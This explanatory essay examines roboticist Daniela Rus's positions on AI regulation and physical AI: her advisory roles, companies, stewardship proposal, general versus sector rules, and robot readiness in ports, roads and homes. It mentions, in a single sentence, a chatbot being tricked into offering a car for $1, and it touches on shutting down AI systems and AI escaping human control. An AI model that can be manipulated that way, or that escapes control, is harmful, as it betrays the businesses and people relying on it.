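# Daniela Rus on AI regulation and the governance of physical AI

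## Who Daniela Rus is and why robots raise their own regulatory questions

Daniela Rus is a roboticist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and the director of CSAIL, its laboratory for computer science and artificial intelligence. She builds robots and the AI that runs them, and for about a decade she has also explained both to the public and to government. Lawmakers now have to decide what rules such machines should follow. Rus has views on this, though she talks about engineering far more often than about legislation, and she has co-founded companies that the rules would affect.

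Rus taught at Dartmouth College from 1994 to 2004 and has led CSAIL since 2012, according to Gartner's short biography *Daniela Rus*. In July 2026 she received a Bavarian state prize for technology. In *Daniela Rus receives Bavarian Minister-President's High-Tech Prize*, Gordon and Shipps (2026) report for MIT that the selection committee cited her work on soft robots, self-organizing groups of robots, autonomous vehicles and brain-inspired AI. Her group's inventions include a folded robot that a child could swallow to retrieve a swallowed button battery, and small boats that link to form bridges.

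### Her advisory posts

Rus has advised on technology policy in three posts, and working out what she contributed in each takes some care.

The Defense Innovation Board was a panel of outside experts that advised the US Department of Defense. Rus was a voting member on October 31, 2019, when the board unanimously passed its AI Ethics Principles. According to the board's *Open Meeting Minutes* (2019), the debate centered on an "off switch question" about shutting down AI systems. The minutes list Rus among the seven main speakers but don't give her position, so she shares credit for the principles as a whole but can't be linked to a particular clause from this record.

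Her part in the board's next work on AI is clearer. Rus opened the board's discussion of how to test AI on September 15, 2020. She argued that the department needed a systematic approach to deploying AI safely, and that people would gain confidence in a machine and understand its risks through testing, according to the Defense Innovation Board's *Open Meeting Minutes* (2020). She said the department wanted to deploy AI faster, and that to get there "we need to have rigorous, robust procedures for testing", as quoted in Nextgov's *Defense Innovation Board Adopts AI Testing, Digital Workforce Recruitment Resolutions* (2020). She also wanted testers to examine how developers train a system as well as the resulting model, since a model is only as good as its data, according to GovCIO Media's *Defense Board Remote Work Recommendations Can Bolster IT Workforce*.

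Nextgov reported that the board adopted a resolution urging the department to develop its own testing methods without waiting for outsiders. But the official minutes show a vote only on a separate report about remote work, and describe the testing project as ongoing. Quoting Rus's remarks is therefore safer than crediting her with the resolution.

In April 2020 the White House chose Rus for the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST). She said then that AI raised "important scientific and policy questions for the nation and the world", as quoted in The Robot Report's *MIT’s Daniela Rus named to White House science council* (2020). The chair swore her in at the council's June 30 meeting. At the end of the meeting, the council adopted a set of AI recommendations, including a framework for "precision regulations" and standards for trustworthy AI, according to PCAST's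 *Summary of the Meeting* (2020). These should not be treated as her proposals, because a subcommittee had drafted them before she joined, and the slides it presented that day, PCAST's *Enhancing Multi-Sector Engagement in IotF Research and Innovation* (2020), do not list her as a member.

She did speak in favor of a plan that December to create new research institutes shared by universities, industry and government. One of her reasons was that the institutes would offer a space to develop a framework for using technology responsibly and equitably, according to PCAST's *Summary of the Public Meeting* (2020). The council approved the plan unanimously.

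Less is known about Rus's third post, as a US expert in the Global Partnership on AI, an international group that the United States and 14 other countries founded in 2020. The White House science office invited a handful of US experts to join, according to the CMU Robotics Institute, which had a professor among them. MIT Technology Review's *Daniela Rus* describes her as a serving expert, while a 2026 conference biography, SNF Nostos' *Daniela Rus*, describes her as a former one. Neither gives the dates of her service or connects her with a particular recommendation.

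### Her companies

Rus co-founded Liquid AI, Venti Technologies and Themis AI and sits on their boards, according to SNF Nostos. She also co-founded The Routing Company and is a director of Symbotic, a warehouse-automation company, according to Gartner. Rules on AI and robots would affect Liquid AI, Venti and Themis AI differently.

Liquid AI makes AI models that run on the user's own device and do not depend on a remote data center. Strict privacy rules would probably help the company, because customers who keep their data on a phone or in a car have fewer privacy risks to worry about. A law that required the same paperwork from every developer of general-purpose models would hurt Liquid AI more than it would hurt Google. In a 2026 interview, NOVA's *The Future of AI and Us with Daniela Rus*, Rus explained that Liquid AI has partnered with Mercedes to build a voice assistant for drivers.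 The assistant is meant to operate some of the car's controls, so car-safety rules could apply to the company too.

Venti automates trucks in the Port of Singapore, so rules for ports and industrial yards could determine whether its business is viable. Tough rules for driverless vehicles on public roads would cost it little. If regulators required an expensive safety approval for ports and yards, Venti would have to pay for it, but would then have some protection from newcomers who couldn't afford it.

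Themis AI sells software that estimates the uncertainty in an AI model's output. The company would gain customers from any rule that requires developers to show that their models are reliable.

When Rus recommends on-device AI for safety, or describes ports as a good place for driverless trucks, she is also describing what her companies sell. This doesn't show that her business interests shape her views, and not all of those interests give her a reason to want lighter rules.

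### How a robot's failures differ from a chatbot's

Physical AI is AI that perceives and acts in the physical world through a machine such as a robot, vehicle or drone. Many people also call it embodied AI. Rus uses "embodied intelligence" more narrowly to mean a body whose design reduces the computation required, such as a soft gripper that molds itself around a cup.

A driverless car, for example, measures the road with cameras and laser sensors, uses a model to work out what is there and what to do, then turns the wheel or presses the brake with motors, and repeats the process. In the NOVA interview, Rus asked listeners to imagine a car at 60 miles an hour that had to wait five or ten seconds for an answer from the cloud. At that speed a car covers about 27 meters every second, so it would travel some 130 meters without instructions during a five-second wait. Five seconds is a long delay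 for a modern network, but even in a tenth of a second the car would travel almost three meters.

A person can usually check a chatbot's answer before a mistake in it does harm, although some people believe what they read and some AI agents now act without asking. A mistake by a self-driving car moves a heavy object, which can injure people who never agreed to use the product, and it can be over before anyone could step in. A regulator who accepts human checking as a safeguard for a chatbot's advice therefore can't rely on it for the car.

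A robot's safety also depends on its surroundings. Rus said that Boston sees few driverless cars because snow and rain give the sensors trouble. The same car with the same software may be safe in one city or season and unsafe in another, so a finding that "the model" is safe means little without knowing where and when it will operate. Safety also depends on the people around the robot. In *What “Safe Robot” Means*, Rachman, Lemon and Brady (2026) imagine a care home in 2036 where humanoid robots fetch and carry, and give the example of a request for a "nice and toasty" bath. Water that suits one resident could scald another.

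Deliberate attacks also become more dangerous. Rus said that physical systems inherit every problem of digital ones and add their own. Her example was an attacker who uses Wi-Fi to swap a car's controls, so that turning left makes the car accelerate. She said researchers have already demonstrated such attacks. Her group began its work on autonomous driving in 2015 with a meeting called "Autonomous Cars: What Can Go Wrong?", which included philosophers, ethicists and science fiction writers as well as engineers. She concluded that engineers should build in guardrails from the start, and that some problems have technical solutions while others need "societal compacts and laws". She did not say which problems belong in which group, which is most of what a regulator has to work out.

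### The kinds of rules at issue

Sector-specific rules cover one field, such as cars or medical devices, and that field's regulator usually enforces them. A general AI law covers AI across many fields. The best-known example is the EU AI Act, adopted in 2024. A single robot can fall under both, and some robots fit neither very well. Car regulators have decades of experience with brakes and crash tests, but no regulator has comparable experience with a humanoid robot that cooks, lifts a patient and answers the door.

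Testing means running a system under known conditions and recording what it does. Anyone can test a system, including its manufacturer. Certification is a formal finding, usually by an independent body, that a system meets a stated standard for a stated use. A certificate for a truck in a fenced yard does not cover its use on a highway, and a system cannot be certified until someone has written a standard.

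### Where she started: 2017 and 2018

Rus set out her early view of AI risk in a 2017 talk, *Remarks about AI*. She argued that AI is "just a tool", good or bad depending on what people do with it. She then addressed the fear that machines would take over by separating narrow AI, which does one thing, from general AI, which would match or exceed people across a broad range of mental tasks. Her example of narrow AI was AlphaGo, Google's Go-playing program, which she said couldn't handle a larger board or play chess or Go Fish. Nobody knew how to get from narrow to general AI, she said, so most experts thought people were "decades away from even having to worry about it".

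Rus (2018) was blunter the next year in *Rise of the robots*, in the Financial Times. She wrote that fears of an AI apocalypse were "hugely inflated" because AI came nowhere close to people in perception, reasoning, communication and creativity. It also lacked social intelligence and couldn't combine ideas in unfamiliar ways. She wrote that these limits would keep it from "out-thinking humanity". She borrowed her MIT colleague Max Tegmark's comparison that being for or against AI is like being for or against fire, and added that people can still choose how they handle fire.

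This argument assumes that AI would remain unable to do what it could not do in 2018, but several of those limits did not last.

The claim about reasoning is now out of date. By late 2026, AI systems had proved theorems that had defeated mathematicians for decades, and it is hard to see how they could have done so without combining ideas in unfamiliar ways. The contrast with AlphaGo no longer holds either, since one model can now write software, discuss a contract and explain a chess opening. The "decades away" estimate is the most outdated, as serious forecasters now give estimates in years. Rus has changed her own position on creativity. In the NOVA interview, she listed it, along with "even empathy", among the powers that AI can give people.

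Only perception and movement in the physical world remain on the list. Rus (2025) wrote in *To Interact With the Real World, AI Will Gain Physical Intelligence* that even the most sophisticated digital models struggle there and have no grasp of physics. In 2026 she still thought that humanoids lacked common sense and fine control. She was impressed that robots had outrun people in a half marathon in China, but pointed out that the course was smooth and had no obstacles. Her 2017 warning that robots would struggle with fine motor skills and unpredictable movement has held up much better than her remarks on reasoning. These physical limits are less reassuring than they sound, because many arguments about extreme risk concern systems that plan, persuade or break into computers, none of which requires a robot.

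In the 2017 talk, Rus expected self-driving technology to cut road deaths significantly before the end of the decade. That didn't happen, and in 2026 she was still describing the technology as ready for closed or slow-moving environments.

In 2017, Rus proposed "concrete benchmarks that tell us when we actually need to worry", so that people who knew the warning signs could "hit the brakes" in time. AI companies later built safety frameworks on a similar idea, in which reaching a given level of capability requires particular safeguards. Rus did not name any benchmarks, or say who should measure them and who would have the power to call a halt. She also assumed that the worst case could not arrive overnight.

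She does not seem to have said publicly since then whether she still finds the fears inflated. When the NOVA host asked about dangers, she said again that AI and robots are tools, and spoke of "supervillains" who would misuse them. She did not discuss systems that escape human control. She said that large models were showing diminishing returns and that there was a limit to what their methods could achieve. The rapid progress of 2026 gives little support to that claim, and she made it immediately before presenting her own group's alternative, the small networks on which Liquid AI was founded.

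### What she has put on the record

Rus published two books in 2024 with the writer Gregory Mone, *The Heart and the Chip*, about robots, and *The Mind's Mirror*, about AI. According to Kirkus Reviews' *The Mind's Mirror*, the last of the AI book's three parts is titled "Stewardship". Rus later used that word for her policy proposal. A chapter on societal challenges discusses the worry that people will rely on AI too much, which Rus and Mone write in *An Excerpt from The Mind's Mirror* troubles her "as a mother and a teacher". Her views also appear in opinion pieces, conference talks, interviews and the minutes of the advisory bodies.

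Very little of this concerns particular laws. Her most specific early requests to policymakers were about work and schooling. In 2017 she asked for coding lessons for every child, retraining for displaced workers and a safety net during the transition. The 2025 WIRED essay on physical intelligence does not mention law. In the NOVA interview, which runs for more than an hour, Rus called for laws three times but did not name a statute, a bill or a regulator.

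## Her proposal of AI stewardship, and the choice between general and sector rules

Rus proposed "AI stewardship" on July 10, 2025, in a 25-minute talk on how to govern frontier AI, the most capable models of the day. Digital Watch's *The State of the model* (2025), which contains the transcript, doesn't name the event, but the talk was almost certainly part of the AI for Good Global Summit in Geneva. The summit ran for four days from July 8, according to UN News' *UN summit confronts AI’s dawn of wonders and warnings* (2025). Two other sessions on July 10 took place there, a keynote an hour before her talk and a closing session, recorded in Digital Watch's *AI Governance Dialogue* (2025) and *Closing remarks* (2025).

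The transcript is a better source for quoting the talk than the machine-written summary on the same page. In the summary, Rus seems to call for "oversight mechanisms", a phrase she never used and one that makes her proposal sound more like regulation than it was.

### What she proposed

Rus began by saying that AI is entering many sectors at once while it is still changing, and that its pace "outstrips our ability to build effective governance". She thought this called for new ways to coordinate and share responsibility. She also thought people were better placed than in a sudden crisis such as the pandemic, because they know about these problems and researchers have time to respond.

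She then sorted the risks by when they arrive. Privacy breaches, misinformation and cyberattacks are already here and need immediate attention. For the medium term, she was unsure what would happen to jobs and worried that people would lose expertise. Her long-term risks were damage to the climate and a loss of human agency.

Rus didn't explain the loss of expertise or of agency in the talk, but a story in *The Mind's Mirror*, her 2024 book with Mone, may illustrate what she meant. A taxi driver kept following a navigation app toward a barricaded street, circling the same area three times before Rus suggested that he look up and take a longer way around. On the climate, she said that AI would use 12% of US power by 2030. Forecasts of about that size generally cover all data centers, so the figure for AI alone would be lower.

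Her list omits bodily injury, which is odd for a roboticist. Sorting risks by date is also of limited help to a regulator deciding what to do first. A data center built this year will draw power for decades, so a government concerned about the long-term climate risk may have to address it as early as it addresses phishing.

Rus defined AI stewardship as a shared "commitment to ensuring that AI evolves in ways" that are good for people and the planet. She said the aim was to guide innovation wisely without slowing it, by solving technical problems, increasing the benefits, reducing the harms, "aligning development" and deploying AI ethically. She spent about a minute on the proposal. Almost any company or government would probably agree to it, so agreeing would commit them to very little.

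She gave more detail about why stewardship is difficult. She said it has to protect privacy while supporting innovation and providing efficiency, transparency and fairness, and that "each of these goals pulls in a different direction".

Suppose a home robot knocks over an elderly man in his kitchen. An investigator wants the camera footage from the minutes before, to learn whether the robot failed to see him or saw him and misjudged the distance. The same footage shows his medicines, his visitors and perhaps him getting dressed. Deleting the robot's video every night protects his privacy, but the investigator may lose the evidence. The manufacturer could keep only the 30 seconds before a hard contact, as a car's event data recorder keeps the last few seconds before a crash. But then nobody can study near misses, or an error that began an hour earlier when the robot mapped the room wrongly.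 Checking for fairness, such as whether the robots hit wheelchair users more often, also requires records from many homes, including homes where nothing went wrong.

Rus recommends running the AI on the robot itself for privacy, and her company Liquid AI sells this kind of AI. This would keep the footage out of the cloud, but somebody would still have to decide who may take a copy after an accident, and they couldn't work that out from a commitment to balance the goals.

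### The book behind the talk

According to the Georgetown library catalog, the "Stewardship" part of *The Mind's Mirror* has chapters on "the dark side of superpowers", technical challenges, societal challenges and jobs, followed by one called "What now?" The talk covers much the same ground in less detail. A reviewer at Solventum (2024), a healthcare company, reported that the threats in the book range from deepfakes to faster creation of weapons of mass destruction. The reviewer also said developers need to be open about where their training data comes from.

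The book comes closer to proposing rules than the talk does. According to a Publishers Weekly review, Rus and Mone call for federal oversight of AI development and want companies to tell consumers when they have used AI to generate content. The disclosure rule is specific enough for an inspector to check compliance. It would do less about the scammers Rus worries about, who have no reason to label their fakes. The call for federal oversight is vaguer. Its meaning depends on which agency would do it and what that agency could forbid, and the review names no agency.

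Rus and Mone also link to a set of policy briefs on AI governance, according to Continuing the Conversation's review, *The Mind's Mirror by Daniela Rus and Gregory Mone* (2024). The reviewer doesn't say whose briefs they are. MIT publishes a series that fits the description, but even if the link is to that series, Rus may not agree with everything in it.

One of the book's safeguards is a technique called data distillation. According to Kirkus Reviews, a developer finds the common features of a data set and builds a new set with the same patterns. For the home robot, this might let researchers study falls without watching video from anyone's kitchen, though the accident investigator would still need the real video.

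### Public money for research and testing

Rus has been more concrete about what governments should pay for. In *The future of AI innovation and the role of academics*, published in the Boston Globe, Rus (2023) argued that academics were the ones trying to understand how large language models work, while companies raced to release them. Universities have "no rush to deploy", she wrote, but they had lost public funding and lacked industry's computing power. She asked for a large-scale research cloud, a shared computing service where academics could manage large data sets, work together across institutions and study the models closely. She expected the benefits to include machine learning that could be certified.

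In the same piece she wrote that AI needed "a more robust ethical and legal framework", because people can't see how the systems reach their results and may come to depend on them. She didn't say what the framework should contain. She ended by warning that, without the research cloud, people risked a future in which they "cannot fully control" their own inventions. She sounded more worried here than anywhere in her 2018 essay dismissing fears of an AI apocalypse, but she was also asking for research funding, and she didn't describe how people might lose control.

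She widened the request in an interview with Aaron Mak of Politico. MIT News quotes her as saying that the US government had invested in energy grids, railroads and the internet, and must now treat "high-performance compute, data stewardship and model evaluation pipelines as public infrastructure". Data stewardship is an older and much narrower term than AI stewardship, and means looking after data sets and controlling access to them.

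Rus said in the Globe that academics would use the research cloud. It isn't clear from the Politico quotation who would build or use each item, so the arrangements below are only plausible.

| Item | Who might build or run it | Who might use it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Computing power | Federal agencies, with universities and cloud companies | Academic researchers and perhaps small firms |
| Data stewardship | Agencies, hospitals and universities that already hold the data | Researchers and developers with permission |
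| Model evaluation | A federal standards body, with outside laboratories | Regulators, buyers and developers |

The computing part has a precedent in the National AI Research Resource pilot, which the National Science Foundation began in January 2024. The pilot gives researchers time on computers that government and industry supply.

Public evaluation matters most for regulation, since a regulator without its own tests has to rely on the company's. It would also cost more for robots than for chatbots. A laboratory can put a million questions to a chatbot overnight, but it needs kitchens, stairs and people for the robot to avoid when it tests a home robot. Rus has an interest in the proposal because she directs a university laboratory that would use the computing power. But her argument doesn't depend on that interest, and outside researchers do need access to the systems they are supposed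 to check.

### General AI law or sector-specific rules

A government that accepts all of this still has to choose between a general AI law and sector-specific rules. Rus does not choose between them in the July talk, the Globe piece, the Politico quotation, the NOVA interview or the published excerpt from *The Mind's Mirror*. The closest she comes is telling NOVA that some problems need "new laws or adjustments of the existing laws".

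Some of her MIT colleagues did choose between general and sector rules. In *A Framework for U.S. AI Governance*, Huttenlocher, Ozdaglar and Goldston (2023) recommended that the United States first apply its existing rules. If the law regulates an activity when a person does it, they wrote, the same regulator should apply the same standards when AI does it. Rus had no recorded part in this work. She is neither an author nor one of the 13 listed committee members, and she wrote none of the shorter briefs in MIT Schwarzman College of Computing's *AI Policy Briefs*.

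Their best argument is that societies have already worked out which activities are dangerous. Medicine, finance and driving have regulators because people got hurt or cheated, so extending those regulators' rules to AI covers many of its riskiest uses without a new statute. "Let's start with things where human activity is already being regulated", Dan Huttenlocher said in MIT EECS's *MIT group releases white papers on governance of AI*. Extending the rules also stops a company from escaping them by handing the job to a machine. A car regulator already knows what a safe stopping distance is, which a new AI agency would have to learn.

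The approach depends on developers stating in advance what a system is for. That works for a truck, but less well for a humanoid robot that its manufacturer sells as "household help" and its owner uses to lift a grandmother out of bed. If the robot's purpose is lifting patients, a medical-device regulator might be responsible. Otherwise, it may be an ordinary consumer product, and the US consumer-safety regulator doesn't approve most products before they go on sale.

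Huttenlocher and colleagues give a partial answer in their discussion of what they call the "fork in the toaster" problem. A user who sticks a fork in a toaster is to blame, but only if people generally understand toasters and electricity. They would usually hold the AI provider responsible unless it can show that the user should have known better and that it couldn't have foreseen or prevented the misuse. By that standard, a warning on page 40 of the robot's manual wouldn't protect the manufacturer, but software that stops the robot from lifting a person might. For general-purpose systems, they suggest that the government could require providers to disclose whether they intend certain uses and to build guardrails against others.

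The case for a general law starts from the gaps between regulators. In *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, a proposal by leadership fellows at Dartmouth College, Verma, Salha and colleagues (2026) argue that the United States has a fragmented mix of federal sector oversight and inconsistent state laws, with no unified way to decide when deployment is safe. They want a single federal agency for AI deployment. Such an agency could help with robots because the same vision model might run in a delivery van, a hospital cart and a home humanoid. If the model fails to recognize people lying on the floor, three regulators could each discover the fault only after an accident in their own sector. A single agency could warn everyone after the first accident, and it wouldn't need to compete with two others for the few engineers who understand the model.

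The European Union has tried to combine general and sector rules. A care robot, for example, might use machine learning to notice a person in its path and stop. The EU's Machinery Regulation, adopted in 2023 to apply from January 2027, requires an independent assessment of such a safety function if it has "self-evolving behaviour". The AI Act as adopted in 2024 treats AI that performs a safety function in a machine as high-risk if the machinery rules require an independent assessment. The manufacturer must then meet the machinery rules on hazards such as crushing and electric shock, as well as the AI Act's requirements on training data, record-keeping, human oversight and cybersecurity. To limit duplication, the Act allows one assessment to cover both laws.

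So the reach of the general law depends on a phrase in the product law. A lawyer could argue that a model that stops learning before it leaves the factory doesn't have self-evolving behavior, and if that succeeded, the robot might avoid both the independent assessment and the high-risk duties. That argument would be harder to make for liquid networks, which Rus says keep adapting after training. The AI Act leaves cars almost entirely to the EU's vehicle-approval rules. The European Commission proposed in November 2025 to simplify the Act and delay its high-risk rules, so the details of the overlap have been changing.

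The general and sector approaches overlap in practice. The EU's general law relies on product assessors, and the MIT brief allows for a new agency, with a scope "as narrow as possible", to handle what existing regulators can't and to lend them technical staff. The sector approach seems stronger for driverless trucks and surgical robots, whose regulators already know the hazards. For a humanoid robot in the home, somebody has to be responsible for the whole machine, so a government that relies on existing agencies would at least have to give one of them that responsibility.

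### Objections from both sides

Rus's proposal leaves open the choice between general and sector rules. People who think she overstates the risks can object to it, as can people who want firmer rules. Michael Groen, a retired Marine lieutenant general who directed the US Defense Department's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, reviewed *The Mind's Mirror* in *Navigating the Perils and Promise of AI*. He found many of the risks in the book "very speculative" or likely to be managed by a maturing industry, and he expects informed consumers and responsible organizations to deal with many of the problems. He also complains that discussing small business apps alongside killer robots scares customers away without helping them see where the danger is.

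Groen has a point about some items on the list, such as "loss of human agency", which is too vague to measure and of little use to a regulator. But several of the misuses that Rus described in the July talk had already happened. Someone tricked a chatbot into offering an expensive car for $1. Scammers used AI-generated video to impersonate a chief executive on a live call and persuaded an employee to transfer millions of dollars. Groen's trust in informed consumers also fits software better than robots, because a delivery robot can knock down a pedestrian who isn't a customer and so can't punish its maker by switching to a competitor.

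He does agree with Rus and Mone that business leaders, doctors and regulators should know more about AI, and calls this perhaps the book's most important point. He objects to the book's long list of risks but doesn't argue against any particular rule.

Kate Darling's argument poses a harder problem for stewardship, though she wasn't discussing Rus. Darling leads research on robotics, ethics and society at the Robotics and AI Institute, and spoke in Barcelona in March 2026 about robots and work. She said companies "are rewarded for profit" and for being first to market, according to Nextgov's *Robotics ethicist calls for stronger US guardrails as automation accelerates*. In her account, companies follow their ethics boards when the advice costs nothing and ignore them when it conflicts with profit. She also described the "moral crumple zone", the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish's term for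 the way blame falls on the person nearest the machine. Her example was a fatal crash of an Uber self-driving car in Arizona, where the safety driver took much of the blame and the company's failures got less scrutiny.

A voluntary commitment to stewardship has the same weakness as an ethics board. The maker of the home robot might sincerely promise to balance privacy against transparency, then notice that deleting the footage early also destroys evidence that could be used against it in court. In the July talk, Rus didn't say who would stop the company or what penalty it would face. The moderator cut her talk short, but she had already finished discussing governance and moved on to jobs.

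Rus partly addresses this in other work. She told the summit that stewardship "isn't just about laws and standards", which implies that they are part of it, as does the book's call for federal oversight. Rus and Darling also agree that governance can steer innovation without stopping it. In the Globe, Rus contrasted universities with an industry subject to "market demands and day-to-day profit margins", so she sees the problem with incentives. She proposed funding researchers who don't face the same pressure. Those researchers could show that a robot is dangerous but couldn't make its manufacturer withdraw it.

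## Where she thinks robots are ready to work: ports, roads and homes

On January 22, 2026, Rus sat on a panel in Davos with the heads of two robotics companies, Shao Tianlan of MechMind Robotics and Jake Loosararian of Gecko Robotics. According to the transcript in Digital Watch's *Living Autonomously* (2026), she advised anyone deploying a robot to ask first "what does the application need?" and then whether the technology fits. She said the technology sometimes isn't ready to meet the need.

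In Capgemini's *When AI meets robotics*, Rus warned against assuming that a robot that works in one place will work anywhere. She said a robot that does well in a warehouse "may fail completely in a home". People often make this mistake after watching a robot do something impressive. Her test is incomplete, because she didn't say how rarely a robot must fail before the technology counts as a good fit, or who decides. The owner of a container yard and the parent of a toddler would probably accept different failure rates.

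### Ports

Rus said in a May podcast interview, Automated's *Daniela Rus on Humanoid Robots, Physical AI, and the Future of Robotics* (2026), that driverless 40-foot trucks from her company Venti had worked around the clock in the Port of Singapore for more than a year. She had told the Davos audience that human drivers still step in when the weather is bad or the port is busy.

Rus thinks the technology is "really good" for closed, carefully mapped sites, and for simple places where things move slowly and the sensors leave little doubt about what is there. A driverless truck's software has to work out where the truck is, what is around it and what those things will do next. A port makes all of this easier. The map stays accurate because the port controls the site and can notify every truck of a closed lane before any of them reaches it. The fence keeps out cyclists and children. Most people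 inside are trained workers, and the port can discipline anyone who ignores the traffic rules.

Low speed makes stopping much easier because braking distance grows with the square of speed. A car braking hard on a dry road needs about 51 meters to stop from 60 miles an hour, but only about 3 meters from 15. A loaded truck needs more room at either speed. In a yard, a truck that detects an obstacle late can usually stop safely, but stopping suddenly in a freeway lane can cause a crash.

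Weather is still a problem in a port. Singapore never gets snow but often gets heavy rain, and the port handles that by calling in people. Rus argues that ports should automate because they can't find enough drivers, so this backup depends on workers who are already scarce. A storm could also stop the whole fleet at once, and the port would then need many drivers who are still in practice.

How serious this is depends on how often people take over. Rus gave no figures for takeovers or accidents, and she was describing her own company. A regulator in another port would want to see the company's logs before treating Singapore as a precedent.

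### Roads

On public roads, the difficulty is the long tail, the many rare situations that nobody tuned the car for. If one of them comes up once in every million miles, a company that tests its car for 100,000 miles has about a 90% chance of never encountering it. A fleet that drives 271 million miles, as Waymo's has, would encounter it about 270 times.

In the Automated interview, Rus's examples were Boston's snow and rain, which keep driverless cars out of the city, and people there who break traffic rules. Her laboratory has a partial solution for snow, a radar under the car that scans the ground beneath it. Soil texture differs from place to place, so the car can match it to a map and find its position when snow hides the road. No commercial product uses this method yet, and it would not detect a pedestrian stepping out from behind a snowbank.

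Rus's argument for running a car's AI on board instead of in the cloud is strongest at road speeds. During an illustrative delay of 0.2 seconds, a car would travel more than 5 meters at 60 miles an hour, compared with about 1.3 meters at 15 miles an hour. She expects a hybrid system, with large models staying in the cloud for problems that need a lot of information. Her point about delay is sound, but a fast decision can still be wrong. Waymo's cars already drive using an onboard computer, and they have still driven into closed lanes.

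Waymo reported in September 2026 that its self-driving cars had 841 fewer injury crashes over 271 million miles than human drivers would have had, a reduction of 82%, according to Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026). That means roughly 185 injury crashes instead of about 1,025.

Waymo did that analysis itself, but an outside study also found fewer crashes. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body that insurers fund, studied about 50 million miles and found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo vehicles against 4.06 for human drivers, or 68% fewer, as reported in TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). Crash rates were 76% lower in Phoenix and 71% lower in Los Angeles but only 35% lower in San Francisco, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo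 vehicles in San Francisco* (2026).

The differences between cities support Rus's view that readiness depends on the place. But the technology already works in San Francisco, which is open and complex, unlike the settings she praised most. She partly allowed for this in Davos when she counted self-driving cars in geofenced areas (areas with a boundary the software won't let the car cross) among the successes of the past ten years.

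Waymo's cars did much worse in freeway construction zones, and by June 2026 they had entered closed zones more than a dozen times. The company paused freeway rides and recalled nearly 4,000 cars for a software update, according to *Waymo recalls nearly 4,000 robotaxis after cars enter freeway work zones* (Miller, 2026). It later returned to the freeways, and the problem came back. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight closed-lane incidents between October 1 and November 6, and three more on November 9. The next day, a Waymo tried to pass police cars that were holding back traffic and drove briefly onto the shoulder.

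On November 11, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling them "an imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo then paused freeway rides nationwide, according to *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026). By November 30 it had issued two recalls, each covering 4,488 cars, which appears to be the entire fleet. One was for cars that didn't stay stopped when police signaled by hand, which Waymo had already fixed with new software. The other was for the closed lanes. Waymo hadn't found a fix for that problem, so the remedy for now is to keep the cars off freeways.

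California could reasonably act despite the low crash rate, because the eleven closed-lane incidents put cars among people working on foot. Waymo says none of them caused a collision or an injury, so they don't count toward its injury-crash figures. They happened because road crews had temporarily changed the layout of the road, not because of snow or a reckless driver. The cars had to recognize the change from what was in front of them, whereas a port could have updated the map. Waymo had known about this exact problem since at least May and had already tried to fix it, which is good evidence for Rus's view that the long tail is the hard part.

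### Homes

Rus likes to tell a story about a humanoid robot she met at a conference. In the version in McKinsey's *The turning point for real-world robotics*, the robot said it helped people in the home, and its "home" was a shelf with a plant and a watering can. She asked it to water the plant, and it did so clumsily and slowly. Then she asked it to water her friend, and it agreed, took the can and was ready to pour water over the friend's expensive Italian shoes.

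Rus blames a lack of common sense. She told McKinsey that large language models don't have it either, because everything they produce is statistical. The story doesn't prove that these models lack common sense. A good chatbot in 2026 would very probably see the problem if someone described the scene in text, so the fault may lie in that robot's software. But a home robot has a harder job than a chatbot, since it has to notice things that nobody has described, such as a laptop beside the plant, while its arm is moving.

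Her argument about hands is stronger. She asked the Davos audience to try using a phone with their fingernails instead of their fingertips. Robots handle everything that way because they are mostly hard plastic and metal. She can turn a glass without looking because her skin senses forces and twisting quickly and accurately, but robot hands have no comparable sensors. They can move a glass from one place to another, which is much easier than washing it in a sink full of knives. That kind of lifting is enough for a lot of warehouse work, and Symbotic's machines, which she also mentioned, move millions of boxes a day.

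Better training data would help, but video, the cheapest kind, leaves out important information about force, such as how a fridge pushes back when someone bumps into it. Rus said this is why the internet is full of dancing robots, since dancing involves little contact with objects. Her group instead puts sensors on people doing kitchen and construction tasks, and records their muscle forces, posture and gaze.

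Cost is another barrier. Rus said she could supply a robot that folds laundry and loads the dishwasher, but that it might cost half a million dollars. She said it takes a great deal of work to go from a laboratory robot to a few dozen in chosen settings, and then to robots that anyone can buy. She told Automated that humanoids are "not ready for prime time", and told the Davos panel that a general household humanoid is "a long way away", though she did offer the audience a self-driving garbage can.

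Loosararian gave another reason to distrust the videos. Many humanoids that seem to act alone have a person in a headset steering them from another room. A family might pay $40,000 for a home robot, he said, and find that its remote operator could see them getting out of the shower. Venti's trucks also depend on people, but privacy is much less of a concern in a container yard.

Shao was more optimistic. His company delivered more than 10,000 robots in the past year, after taking eight years to deliver its first 10,000. He argued that robots don't need human dexterity to be useful, and said he had tested this by using only three fingers for several hours. He couldn't manage chopsticks but got by with a spoon and a knife. His three fingers could still feel, however, so the test doesn't address Rus's complaint that robot fingers can't. Shao is right that much factory work requires neither a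 full set of fingers nor a sense of touch.

Rus's "long way away" is best read as a rough estimate. In Davos she teased Elon Musk for saying in 2017 that people would be asleep at the wheel by 2019, but her own 2017 forecast about road deaths was also too optimistic. Her career suggests that progress could also come sooner than expected. As a student she wrote navigation software that failed because sonar measured distance too crudely, but the same algorithms started to work when laser scanners arrived. A good artificial skin might bring a similar improvement to robot hands.

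### From "not ready" to "not allowed"

Rus's view that humanoids aren't ready is an engineering judgment. She didn't ask in any of these four conversations for a law to keep them out of homes or to confine driverless trucks to ports. When McKinsey asked about safety, she said people need to put "mechanisms" in place to make robots safe and trustworthy, and the ones she described were technical. When Capgemini asked what policymakers should do, she said AI in physical systems should be transparent, accountable and explainable, and called for policies on data, jobs and access to AI infrastructure.

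Rus's test of whether a robot is ready doesn't separate robots that work badly from robots that are dangerous. A buyer can return a robot that folds shirts badly, but one that might drop a child gives a regulator reason to step in. A lawmaker who quotes Rus in support of a ban therefore has to supply the argument about harm.

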